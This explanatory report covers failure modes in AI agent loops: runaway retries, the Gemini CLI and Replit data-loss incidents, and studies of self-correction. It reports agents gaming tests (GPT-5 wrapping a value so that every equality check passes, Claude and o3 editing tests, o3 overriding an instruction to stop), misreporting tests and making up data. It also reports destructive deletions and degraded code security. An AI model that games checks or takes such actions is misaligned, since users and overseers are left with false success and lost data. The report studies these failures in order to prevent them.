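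Like other retries, this loop handles random slips well but not errors with a lasting cause. Suppose a model update adds a sentence of explanation before every plan, and the parser rejects any text before the plan. Every reply then fails, and the loop keeps calling the model until someone stops the program. Because the code discards the parser's error, the model probably never receives an explanation of what was wrong with its reply.

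A cap on retries would have almost no downside for LiteRAG's users. If the model gets the format wrong 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, five attempts in a row would fail only about once in 3.2 million plans ($0.05^5$).

NVIDIA's *AI virtual assistant for customer service* is a blueprint, a reference application that comes with tools and guidance for deploying it. If the model returns an empty or malformed reply, with neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds "Respond with a real output." to the history as a user message and calls the model again. The loop has no cap on retries and no time limit.

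The same loop, with the same sentence, appears in LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot*, a tutorial that builds an airline assistant. According to a comment in the code, the loop is there because the model sometimes returns an empty response. NVIDIA's developers may have copied the loop from this tutorial. Hou and colleagues left tutorials out of their sample, so this one is not among the 68, but any application built from it could contain the fault.

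In both the tutorial and NVIDIA's code, the loop runs inside the node that calls the model, so LangGraph's recursion limit should count the whole loop as one step, however many times it calls the model. A developer who knows about the limit could reasonably believe that it covers this loop.

The accidental limit that would eventually stop bisheng's repeated searches gives little protection here, because each retry adds only the one short sentence, roughly ten tokens. A conversation with 100,000 tokens of room left could go through about 10,000 retries before the input became too long, and each retry would send the whole conversation to the model again. LiteRAG's loop may have no such limit, since Hou and colleagues describe no growth in its input.

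### Why 0.7% is not the share of agents at risk

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but this does not mean that 99.3% of agent projects are safe from runaway loops. The analyser covers only Python projects built with eight frameworks, and when it is unclear whether a default or configurable limit is effective, it assumes the limit works. It can also miss loops of the kind it is built to find.

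Hou and colleagues looked for cases the analyser had missed by giving the same task to two simpler methods, Codex examining a whole project and GPT-5.5 reading the files one at a time. The two methods flagged 239 places in the code that the analyser had not reported, and seven of these were real failures. Codex found only 50 of the 68 known failures and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, so it presumably missed some of the unknown ones too. The comparison covered only the 264 projects in which the analyser had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285.

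The study's definition leaves a larger gap because it excludes loops in which the agent makes no progress but the code gives no sign of it. Albergotti's Codex run may have been such a loop, because reviewing data is a sensible step and the code would not show that the agent was reviewing the same data repeatedly. An agent capped at 500 steps can also waste 490 of them without the analyser flagging it.

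Signs of this kind of loop appear only while the agent is running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes several ways to detect such loops. A scaffold can store a short fingerprint of each action and its result, and raise an alarm when a recent fingerprint repeats. It can also measure how similar consecutive actions are in meaning, or track progress on the task and intervene after a set number of steps without progress. The first method would probably have missed the accounting agent's loop because the agent varied its corrections, but a count of reconciled records would have caught it quickly.

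The findings may also overstate the risk. Hou and colleagues identified the failures from source code, not from observed incidents, so nobody knows how often any of the 68 loops has actually run away. An agent may also have protection outside its code that the analyser cannot detect, such as a spending cap on the account that pays for the model or a server that cuts off long requests. Either could limit a confirmed failure to minor harm.

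The required model error may be rare in ordinary use, but Hou and colleagues also consider a user who causes it on purpose. This user needs no access to the code. A document or request that makes the model keep producing rejected output may be enough, and the operator pays for the calls. The frequency of accidental runaway loops is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that accepts input from strangers.

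### How 663 agent configurations stop

Many developers set an agent's limits in a configuration file, a text file that lists things such as the model, the tools and the step limit. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, developed a formal language for describing such agents and used it to check real configurations from GitHub. In this formal language an agent normally stops by calling a "terminate" tool, which hands back the current result without starting another round. Many configurations have no such tool, so Liu went through 663 of them to see what else could end a run and found six mechanisms:

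| Mechanism | What ends the run | Does it depend on the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on iterations | A fixed count | No |
| Text matching, as in AutoGen | A set phrase in the model's output | Yes |
| Cap on conversation rounds | A fixed count | No |
| The framework's own logic, as in CrewAI | Code that detects a finished answer | Probably |
| End point in a workflow without cycles, as in Dify | The workflow runs out of steps | No |
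| Delegation switched off | The agent cannot pass the work on to another agent | No, but it blocks only one kind of loop |

The last column is not part of Liu's analysis, which treats all six mechanisms as functionally equivalent because each ends the loop by returning the current result. That is fair once a mechanism takes effect, but only some are certain to. For example, a phrase match never ends a conversation in which neither agent writes the phrase. Liu gives a count only for the cap on iterations, which 86 of the 663 configurations used.

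Liu also proves that a loop capped at $n$ rounds ends within $n$ rounds even if the model never calls the terminate tool, provided that every model call and tool call eventually returns. The total cost is then at most the number of calls multiplied by the price of the most expensive one. The last call is usually the most expensive when the agent's history grows, so multiplying by the price of the first call underestimates the worst case.

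Liu checked 835 configurations for these six mechanisms and found that 483 had no terminate tool. In 300 of those 483, the framework was supposed to stop the agent, and another 95 had a cap on iterations. The remaining 88, about 11% of all the configurations, had no stopping mechanism that Liu could detect.

Liu's check warns about a configuration that has a cap but no terminate tool, because a cap cuts the agent off instead of letting it finish. A configuration with a terminate tool but no cap passes that check and gets at most a separate warning about the missing step limit. Hou and colleagues would say the first loop has an effective limit and the second doesn't, because only the model can call the terminate tool. Their test is better for preventing runaway bills, although Liu is right that an agent that always runs into its cap has something wrong with it.

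The 11% is much higher than Hou and colleagues' 0.7%, but it doesn't show that unbounded loops are 15 times as common, because Liu's check reads configuration files and a project's limits may be in its Python code instead. When Liu examined 50 reported errors by hand, 23 were false alarms because the missing setting was somewhere else. These included 4 of the 14 errors about step limits. None of the 50 were about a missing terminate tool, so they don't directly test the 88. Liu also reports that 94.1% of the configurations are "structurally incomplete", which means that the file alone does not fully define an agent. Most of these agents may run and stop correctly, because the rest of the definition is in the code.

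## A coding agent that kept moving files after a failed command

In July 2025 a coding agent emptied a user's project folder in a run too short for an ordinary step limit to stop. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, who calls himself a "curious product manager" and not a developer, according to a news report that Slashdot carried. He was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and had asked it to reorganise a folder.

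AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the episode to 21 July and records it as permanent deletion. It reports that the agent misread a failed attempt to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwrote all but one of the files it moved. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives the same account. Both are based on Gupta's account, but he later withdrew the most important part in a reply on the GitHub issue he had opened: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search."

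That reply comes second-hand from a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who quoted it at the end of a long thread about Gupta's write-up, which the site frontpage reproduces. The quotation links to the issue and includes Gupta's apology for the alarm. The reply's explanation fits the other evidence better than overwriting does. Overwriting is still a hazard on Windows, though, and the way it works explains why so many people believed the first version.

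### The run, command by command

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was running in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files inside it to "anuraag_xyz project". The run then went roughly like this:

1. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was running in, and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the parent folder, in this case Gupta's desktop. The agent treated the command as successful.
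3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. In Command Prompt, the older of Windows' two command lines, the asterisk here covers the files but not the subfolders.
4. It listed the old folder, which now held only subfolders.
5. It set about moving the subfolders separately.
6. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and could not find it. The agent searched several times, tried to bring the files back and failed.

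The agent's closing message said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that the data was lost. The agent was right that the location was unknown, but the data was not lost.

### How a missing folder can turn a move into an overwrite

The Windows `move` command can either move or rename a file, depending on what exists at the destination. If the destination P is a folder, `move a.txt P` puts the file inside it. If P doesn't exist, the command renames `a.txt` to P, as cmd.konomi.app's *Move to a Different Directory* explains. If P is already a file, the command replaces it, usually after a confirmation prompt.

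Suppose an agent tries to move three files, `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, one at a time into a folder P that does not exist, with overwrite prompts turned off. The first move renames `a.txt` to P. The second replaces that file with `b.txt`, and the third replaces it with `c.txt`, so only the contents of `c.txt` survive, under the name P. With $n$ files, every command succeeds and the agent destroys $n-1$ of the files.

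In his write-up, Gupta applied this mechanism to the wildcard command in item 3, arguing that Windows had expanded the asterisk into separate moves, each overwriting the last. He said he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The analysis was wrong about the wildcard. According to cmd.konomi.app, Command Prompt refuses a wildcard move when the destination is missing. Commenters on Hacker News gave the message as "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".

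Command Prompt also asks before it overwrites a file, unless the command includes the `/y` switch or comes from a batch file (a stored script), according to Microsoft's *Move* documentation. Gemini CLI's documentation says that on Windows it runs each command through `cmd.exe /c`, which passes a single command to Command Prompt without a batch file. PowerShell, the newer command line, would not have produced the chain of overwrites either. According to Microsoft, when the folder is missing, PowerShell's `Move-Item` command gives the first file the folder's name and then reports that the file already exists.

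The table sets out what would happen to the three files in each situation.

| What the agent runs | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One wildcard move, folder exists | All three files are in the folder |
| One wildcard move, folder missing, Command Prompt | Error; all three stay where they were |
| One wildcard move, folder missing, PowerShell | `a.txt` is now called P; the other two stay where they were |
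| Three separate moves, folder missing, overwrite question on | `a.txt` is now called P; Windows asks before replacing it |
| Three separate moves, folder missing, overwrite question off | Only the contents of `c.txt` survive, under the name P |
| Three separate moves to `P\`, folder missing | Three errors; all three stay where they were |

The last row comes from a test by a Hacker News commenter. The final backslash specifies that P must be a folder, so the command fails instead of renaming anything. An agent that always included the backslash would avoid this hazard.

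Only one row involves any loss, and it requires separate moves, but the agent moved the loose files with a single command. Overwriting would also have left a file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and a commenter who checked the command output found no such file.

### Where the files probably went

The files did leave the old folder, and a wildcard move works only if the destination is an existing folder. So the path in the command probably pointed to a real folder somewhere other than the desktop. One commenter suggested that Gemini CLI ran its commands from a different starting folder than the model assumed. In that case, `mkdir` would have made the folder in the wrong place.

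Another possibility is that Windows garbled the path. Gupta's folder name contains a space, so the path needed quotation marks in the command. A reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes how certain quoting between PowerShell and Command Prompt can collapse a path to the root of the drive. That matches where Gupta found his files, and the AI Incident Database describes his log as a PowerShell conversation. However, the match doesn't establish the cause, and nobody appears to have published a diagnosis.

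Nobody has established that the folder creation failed. The evidence for the commands and the emptied folder is Gupta's log of the session, which the database calls a purported record, and Gupta himself reported that the destination folder was missing from the desktop. The agent guessed in its closing message that `mkdir` had failed. Gupta's AI-assisted write-up presented that guess as the explanation and added the claim that files were overwritten, and WinBuzzer reported both as fact.

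### Why the loop needed no retry

The accounting agent kept retrying because its tool kept failing. Gupta's agent moved the files without any sign of an error, so a cap on retries would not have been triggered. The basic loop calls the model again after every tool call, and that was enough for the agent to keep acting on its mistake. Moving the loose files and then the subfolders would have been correct if the new folder had been on the desktop.

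The harm grew with each of these steps. If the run had stopped after `mkdir`, Gupta's project would have been untouched, with at most a stray empty folder. After the next command, all his loose files were somewhere unknown. By the end, according to the agent's closing message, the project folder was empty. This is the type of loop amplification in which later steps build on a stored mistake.

The agent did look at the result of its first move, but it looked at the old folder. A folder with no files left in it is what the agent would find if the files had gone to the right place, and also if they had gone to the wrong one. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds where they were:

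$$\frac{P(\text{right place} \mid \text{files gone})}{P(\text{wrong place} \mid \text{files gone})} = \frac{P(\text{right place})}{P(\text{wrong place})} \times \frac{1}{1}$$

The listing therefore looked like confirmation and carried no information about the destination.

A loop can also repair a mistake when its effect is visible. One commenter in the same thread posted part of a session in which Claude, Anthropic's model, decided to remove an unused function to clear a warning. It deleted the whole source file instead, noted the mistake in its next message and ran an undo command. The undo worked only because the commenter had told the agent to save a version after every command.

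Visible evidence does not always prevent such errors. Another commenter's agent started writing an app's database code, a to-do item that was already ticked off. The directory already contained that code, which should have counted against the agent's assumption that the task was still to be done, but the agent deleted the files and wrote new ones. When the commenter asked why, it replied that it had thought it was supposed to do the task. The commenter had saved a version beforehand and lost little. These anecdotes come from people posting under screen names, so they illustrate the mechanism but not how common it is.

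The scaffold can also be at fault. The commenter with the deleted source file had also seen coding tools that didn't tell the model whether a terminal command had worked, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. Without that information, a model may assume the command succeeded.

### What one look at the folder would have changed

In a write-up reported by WinBuzzer, Gupta faulted the agent for never performing a "read-after-write" check, in which a program reads back what it has just written. If `mkdir` really had failed, one extra step, listing `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` before the first move, would have returned an error, and the agent could have stopped with every file in place.

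If the folder existed in the wrong place, the same check would probably have passed, because the relative path that sent `mkdir` there would have sent the listing there too. A check can catch this kind of error only if it doesn't rely on the assumption that caused it. The agent could have looked for the folder by its full path on the desktop. It could also have moved a single file and asked Gupta whether it had arrived, which would have limited the damage to one misplaced file.

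The agent's permissions made checking its work harder. It repeatedly told Gupta that it could see and interact only with files inside the project directory, yet its shell commands had just moved files out of that directory. An agent cannot directly verify what it writes to places it cannot read. Here, it might have been able to get around the restriction by using a shell command to list files in the places that `move` had reached.

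The agent also announced that the files were gone without searching the rest of the drive. Gupta then asked Gemini and Claude to analyse the incident, and later said their answers sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". Searching the whole drive for one known file name would have corrected the story at any point before WinBuzzer published it. Gupta eventually ran such a search, but the database entry still describes permanent deletion.

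### When one command does all the damage

WinBuzzer pairs the case with one from about a week earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that the coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform, had deleted his company's live production database. His data was eventually recoverable, and Replit's chief executive called the event "unacceptable".

Stopping the run right after the first wrong action would have spared Gupta almost all the harm, because his files had not yet moved. It would probably have spared Lemkin very little, because the database was gone once the deletion had run. The comparison is not exact, because the Replit agent may have run more than one destructive command. The AI Incident Database's title for the case refers to "commands" in the plural, carried out during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software).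 The agent also made up data and misreported its tests, according to WinBuzzer, and a loop may have played some part in that. But the deletion did not need a long chain of plausible steps to become a disaster.

In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user describes an agent that set out to delete one folder on the desktop. The user attributes the damage to nested quotation marks, which left the delete command pointing at the root of the drive, and had to reinstall Windows afterwards. The agent had included a check in the same line for whether the folder still existed, but it came after the deletion and would have passed even with the whole drive wiped, since the folder would be gone.

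Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a similar October 2025 report by the developer Mike Wolak in *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Claude Code had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything beneath it without asking, from the top of his Linux file system. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages from the command's attempts to delete system files. These attempts all happened inside a single tool call, which the scaffold could not interrupt, so even a limit of one step would have allowed them.

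## Experiments in which self-correction made behaviour worse

Gupta's agent kept going because its history contained no sign of trouble. A self-correction loop is meant to reveal trouble after each attempt. Most coding agents rely on one, and it often works, but researchers have found settings in which extra rounds made the result worse. In some, agents broke their instructions to satisfy a faulty check. In others, a model that received no check damaged code that was initially sound.

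### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with expected values. An agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the code, editing the test, or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected value, and all three get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) exposes dishonest passes by altering the tests so that correct code fails them.

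ImpossibleBench uses tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a test that required `f(2)` to equal 4 now requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so `f(2)` has to equal both 4 and 5. The task description stays the same. The prompt forbids the agent to edit the tests and tells it to stop if it finds a flawed one.

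An agent that passes an impossible task has therefore departed from the description or edited the tests. Zhong and colleagues call this cheating, and a model's cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks it passes. A model can cheat in this sense without recognising that the test is wrong.

For SWE-bench, the researchers kept an altered test only if both the known correct fix and the untouched code failed it, which left 349 tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks had no standard solutions, so they did not get this check.

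Eight models from 2025 attempted the tasks. On SWE-bench, each agent had a command line, a file editor and up to 50 turns, and could read and change the test files. Agents could submit their work up to ten times, and the scaffold reported the failed tests after each submission.

On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9%. The LiveCodeBench agents had no tools by default, so the two settings differ in more than their tasks. Giving agents more tools on SWE-bench increased both honest performance and cheating.

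### One submission compared with several

Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could submit several times with agents that could submit only once, to measure how much the loop contributed. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models become more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

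Five percentage points is a modest effect, and most of the cheating happened without the extra submissions. But an agent with one submission still gets feedback, because it can run the tests itself as often as its turns allow. In two of the runs that *ImpossibleBench* describes step by step, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 each ran the tests repeatedly, found the contradiction and built a way around it before their only submission. The comparison therefore measures only the added effect of official feedback. The total effect of feedback is probably larger, though the experiment can't show by how much.

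If a share $q$ of a developer's tasks have wrong tests, the averages imply that the extra submissions add roughly $3(1-q)$ solved tasks and $5q$ cheats per 100 tasks. These are equal when $q = 3/8$. Few developers have wrong tests for more than a third of their tasks, so the loop normally adds more solutions than cheats.

However, a cheat does more harm than a visible failure because it looks like success. If one hidden cheat does as much harm as ten extra solutions do good, the break-even point falls to $q = 3/53$, or about 6%. A large project with old tests could plausibly exceed that. The estimate is also slightly generous because it counts every pass on an ordinary task as genuine. When the researchers checked some ordinary passes that an automated monitor had flagged, most were also cheats.

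### How rejected agents changed course

A few of the transcripts show how a run goes wrong, which the averages do not. In one task, GPT-5 had to add an error code to a component of Django, a framework for building websites. The altered test required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 implemented the feature correctly, but the test failed. The model reread the test, noticed the contradiction, wrote that it must not modify the tests and submitted its work, which scored zero.

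After five failed attempts with the correct solution, GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object whose equality check returns "true" for any string, and every test passed. Its final message explained that the wrapper was there to satisfy the test's odd expectations.

This run is a clear case of amplification. GPT-5 followed its instructions at first and stopped only after the scaffold had repeatedly rejected the compliant answer. If the scaffold had accepted one submission, the user would have received correct code, one failing test and an explanation of why the test could not pass. The wrapper is worse than a failed task because any later code that checks the error code against the wrong string will find a match.

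GPT-4.1 went wrong in a different way on Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. Its first submission fixed the reported bug, but an altered test still failed. Its second was based on a wrong diagnosis and removed some of an object's methods. Its third hard-coded the string that the test expected. Its fourth made an object change its own class partway through the test, which GPT-4.1 described as "a bit hacky but is what will satisfy the test". Throughout the transcript, GPT-4.1 treated the test as a correct description of the software, and each reported failure led it further from the fix it had already made.

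The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated, and the researchers had only 13 cheating transcripts to classify from its runs on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks across two scaffolds.

### Letting the agent stop

The prompt in this experiment told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the scaffold had no way to accept a decision to stop. It returned each failed submission with feedback for the agent to continue. In the transcript of the o3 run, the model noted the instruction to stop, then reasoned that it could not just stop because its job was to fix the issue.

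Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had a much weaker effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

For GPT-5 and o3, the exit changed the cheating rate far more than extra submissions changed the average rate. This suggests that most of their cheating depended on having no accepted way to report a problem. But adding the exit also changed the prompt, which now gave the agents an exact phrase to use and clearly described when to use it. A scaffold that accepted the phrase and then asked for another attempt would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the exit. If the exit itself matters, a run-until-done mode is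 risky for such models because it removes the exit.

Claude Opus 4.1 may have responded less because it often presented its changes as reasonable, and an agent that believes its solution is legitimate has no reason to ask for a person. In one run, it was updating Django's database connection to use a new setting name in place of an old one. It first gave priority to the new name, as the task required. After the altered test failed, it reversed the priority and described this as backward compatibility. Editing the test files accounted for over 79% of Claude models' cheats on the conflicting tasks. Making those files read-only worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, but models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a specific test.

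The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated, and the size of the effect varied with the task. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tested a prompt on small problems could greatly overestimate how well it prevents cheating on harder ones.

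Hiding the tests altogether cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Agents need to know which tests fail so they can fix real mistakes, but they can use the same information to work out what a cheat has to produce.

### The same benchmark with models from 2026

*The Memory Trap* (2026) ran more recent Anthropic models on ImpossibleBench. It compared agents that started from nothing with agents that had notes from earlier sessions, which were harmless. It did not compare one submission with several, so it does not repeat the experiment above. The table gives the share of finished runs in which the agent cheated.

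| Model | Without notes | With notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

Without notes, Opus 4.8 cheated less than Opus 4.7, and Sonnet 5 less than Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 had the lowest rate in the table but still cheated in more than a fifth of its finished runs. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the two studies limited their runs differently.

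Notes raised the rate in four of the five models. With Opus 4.8, the agent modified the tests in 68% of all sessions, up from 21%. Notes extend a loop beyond a single run because text saved in one session becomes input to the next. Clearing an agent's history between attempts would not remove their influence if the scaffold also loads them.

The cheating rates for finished runs may be too high. *The Memory Trap* capped each run at 300 messages, and an honest agent can never pass an impossible task, so honest agents may have hit the cap more often than cheating ones. Leaving out the capped runs would then remove more honest runs than cheating ones. The study's pooled rates may instead be too low, because they count capped runs as honest and some of those agents might have cheated with more time.

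### Ten rounds of revision on secure code

The agents in ImpossibleBench received precise feedback from a faulty check. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) studied a loop with no such feedback. The researchers started with ten pieces of C and Java code that performed sensitive jobs, such as checking passwords or building database queries. Automated tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws in any of them. The researchers asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, to change each piece, then gave it the result with another request of the same kind, for ten rounds.

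Each piece of code went through this process four times, once for each kind of request. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make the code faster or leaner, to add features, to improve its security, or simply to make it better. This produced 40 sequences and 400 versions. After every round, the researchers scanned the new version with automated tools and reviewed it by hand. They did not share the findings with GPT-4o, which received only the code and the next request.

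| Request | Flaws found | Critical flaws | Most common type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add features | 158 | 29 | Errors when several tasks run at once (30%) |
| Improve speed or memory use | 124 | 37 | Unsafe use of memory (43%) |
| "Improve" the code | 67 | 14 | Missing checks on input (30%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | Faulty cryptography (21%) |

The average version had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. The number of critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Shukla and colleagues don't state the baseline for that percentage, but it is presumably the first round, since the original code had no known flaws. This makes the percentage hard to interpret, and the averages per version are a better guide.

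One sequence, which used the vague request for improvement, began with a database function that kept the user's text separate from the database command, so that nobody could inject a command of their own. In the second round, GPT-4o simplified the function and removed this protection. In the fourth, it began to build commands by joining text, the classic way to let an attacker inject commands. Later rounds added a cache with weak input checks and then a feature with timing errors. By the tenth round, the function had become a larger system with several places where an attacker could inject commands.

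In the third round, GPT-4o started from an unsafe function, with no indication that the earlier version had been safer. This is the same kind of amplification as in Gupta's folder, where later steps build on a stored mistake.

### Why code without known flaws could only get worse

The design of this experiment favours the finding. The code started with no known flaws, so by the experiment's measure, revision could only leave it the same or make it worse. Real self-correction usually starts with flawed work. The experiment therefore shows that repeated revision can damage good code, but it provides little evidence about whether revision repairs bad code.

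Two of the four requests also did not ask for a correction. A new feature adds code, and more code has more places for flaws. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws. A human programmer who added ten features in a row without a review would introduce flaws too, and the study has no human comparison.

The ten sequences that asked for better security are more relevant. They introduced 38 flaws into code that had no known ones. Security improved overall in 27% of these rounds, mostly in the first three and through simple measures such as checking input. After that, GPT-4o tended to do too much. It replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own, used outdated methods and added layers of protection that did not fit together properly. A request to find problems implies that problems exist, and a model asked ten times will keep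 making changes after it has run out of useful ones.

Shukla and colleagues advise developers to allow no more than three rounds without human review. The advice is cautious and easy to follow, but their data don't identify three as a threshold. In their statistical test, they found differences between the first three rounds and the last three but none between neighbouring rounds, which fits a gradual decline.

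Some of the statistics are also doubtful. The main test of change over time counts independent observations as if the study had 100 unrelated pieces of code, but it had 40 linked sequences. The text gives an effect size of 0.42, but the figures in the appendix give 0.59. These problems make the exact numbers less reliable, though a threefold rise in average flaws is too large for them to explain.

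### Later studies of repeated revision

GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) also tested AI tools on repeated code revision and found that security improved. The tools consistently addressed the most serious problems, including the kind of unsafe database query that GPT-4o introduced. Repeated prompting most clearly improved broader protections, such as the handling of user sessions, which were underdeveloped after the first prompts. Some gaps remained, and the coding tools Cursor and Google Antigravity were still weak at one step in storing passwords safely.

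The two studies are less contradictory than they look. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* began with newly generated code that lacked many protections, so revision had plenty to fix. It also counted protections, while Shukla and colleagues counted flaws. A revision can add an encryption layer but implement it incorrectly, which would improve the first count and worsen the second.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier study of online shopping software, in which researchers collected 450 code samples from nine AI platforms between November 2023 and March 2025. In the final phase, every platform produced working code for every task after the researchers asked for revisions, but the number of security flaws did not fall consistently. The researchers could easily notice a broken shop and report it to the platform. A shop with a security flaw still works for honest customers,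 so a request to fix a malfunction gives the model no reason to fix the flaw.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) aims to prevent security from degrading as a model refines code, and notes that most existing methods are designed for code written in a single attempt. None of this work repeats Shukla and colleagues' experiment on current models with the same code and requests, so it is unknown whether a 2026 model would make secure code less secure as quickly as GPT-4o did.

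### When a model reviews its own answers

Shukla's loop resembles a more general case, in which a model reviews an answer using only its own judgement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes performed worse after trying.

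Simple arithmetic shows why both outcomes are possible. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's answers is correct. In each round of review, the model fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a correct one with probability $h$. The share of correct answers after the round is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f$$

The review helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. This requires $(1-a)f > ah$, where $a$ is the share of answers already correct, $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes, and $h$ is the fraction of correct answers it spoils. When 80% of the answers are already correct, $f$ has to be more than four times $h$, because there are four correct answers to spoil for each wrong one to fix. Over many rounds, the share of correct answers settles at $f/(f+h)$ wherever it began.

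The table uses $f = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, which are chosen for illustration.

| Starting point | After one round | After three rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers correct | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Half correct | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Half correct, and a reliable check ends the loop at a correct answer | 65% | 83% | 100% |

With the same reviewing skill, a model makes perfect work worse but improves poor work. This may explain much of why GPT-4o damaged secure code while *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* reported improvements. It also suggests that self-review without outside feedback will tend to become less useful as models improve, unless they get better at leaving correct answers alone. A stronger model starts with a higher $a$, so review can fix fewer errors and spoil more correct answers.

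The last row of the table shows the effect of a reliable outside check. The model is no better at fixing mistakes than before, but it can no longer make a correct answer wrong, because the loop ends when the check accepts one.

### What outside feedback adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much it helps recent leading models to learn whether each answer they submit is correct. The models submitted answers repeatedly, either with this feedback or without it. Feedback helped most on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With feedback, the models achieved 90% of their total gain from repeated submission by the fifth attempt. Without it, they took up to 14 attempts.

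Retrying still had limits when the model received feedback. On three other benchmarks, 92% to 100% of unsolved runs ended after the model had begun to repeat similar answers, well before it had used up its budget. This fits the earlier evidence that attempts by the same agent are far from independent. A verdict of "wrong" rules out one answer but gives no information about the right one, and a model with no new answers to try will soon produce a near-copy of its last one.

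The experiment also had a perfect way to check answers, because the benchmark included the correct ones. Agents in real use rarely have this and instead rely on tests, scanners or a second model's opinion, each of which sometimes rejects good work or accepts bad work.

*Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested, under more realistic conditions, a loop that finds a security flaw in generated code, asks a model to repair it and verifies the result, with a limit on the number of rounds. The loop could increase the amount of code that was both secure and correct. The gains were clearest when a repair involved a single file, because the model could often make a local change without affecting anything else. Across a whole project, the loop was less stable, and later rounds often dealt with side effects of earlier repairs.

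The study concludes that more rounds are useful only when verification can clearly check each round's change. This explains why the same method can do well on one file and badly on a project. A test of one function shows fairly precisely which change caused a failure. After a repair that touches six files, a failure may come from the original flaw, the repair or a connection between two files, and the model has to guess which.

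### Which feature of the feedback decides the direction

A loop can be unsafe even when its feedback comes from outside the model, although the work of Huang and colleagues could suggest otherwise. The tests in ImpossibleBench are external, exact and the same every time, but they are wrong, and the loop pushed agents towards whatever passed them.

A better criterion is whether the check agrees with what the user wants. Suppose each attempt has a probability $r$ of being a genuine solution and a probability $c$ of being a cheat. The check accepts a genuine solution with probability $s$ and a cheat with probability $t$. Since the loop ends with the first accepted attempt, the probability that accepted work is genuine is

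$$\frac{rs}{rs + ct}$$

On an ordinary task with sound tests, the tests accept nearly every correct solution, so $s$ is close to 1. If 40% of attempts are genuine solutions, 2% are cheats and the tests accept all of them, about 95% of the accepted work is genuine. In ImpossibleBench, the tests reject every correct solution, so $s$ is 0 and all accepted work is cheating, however rarely the model cheats on each attempt.

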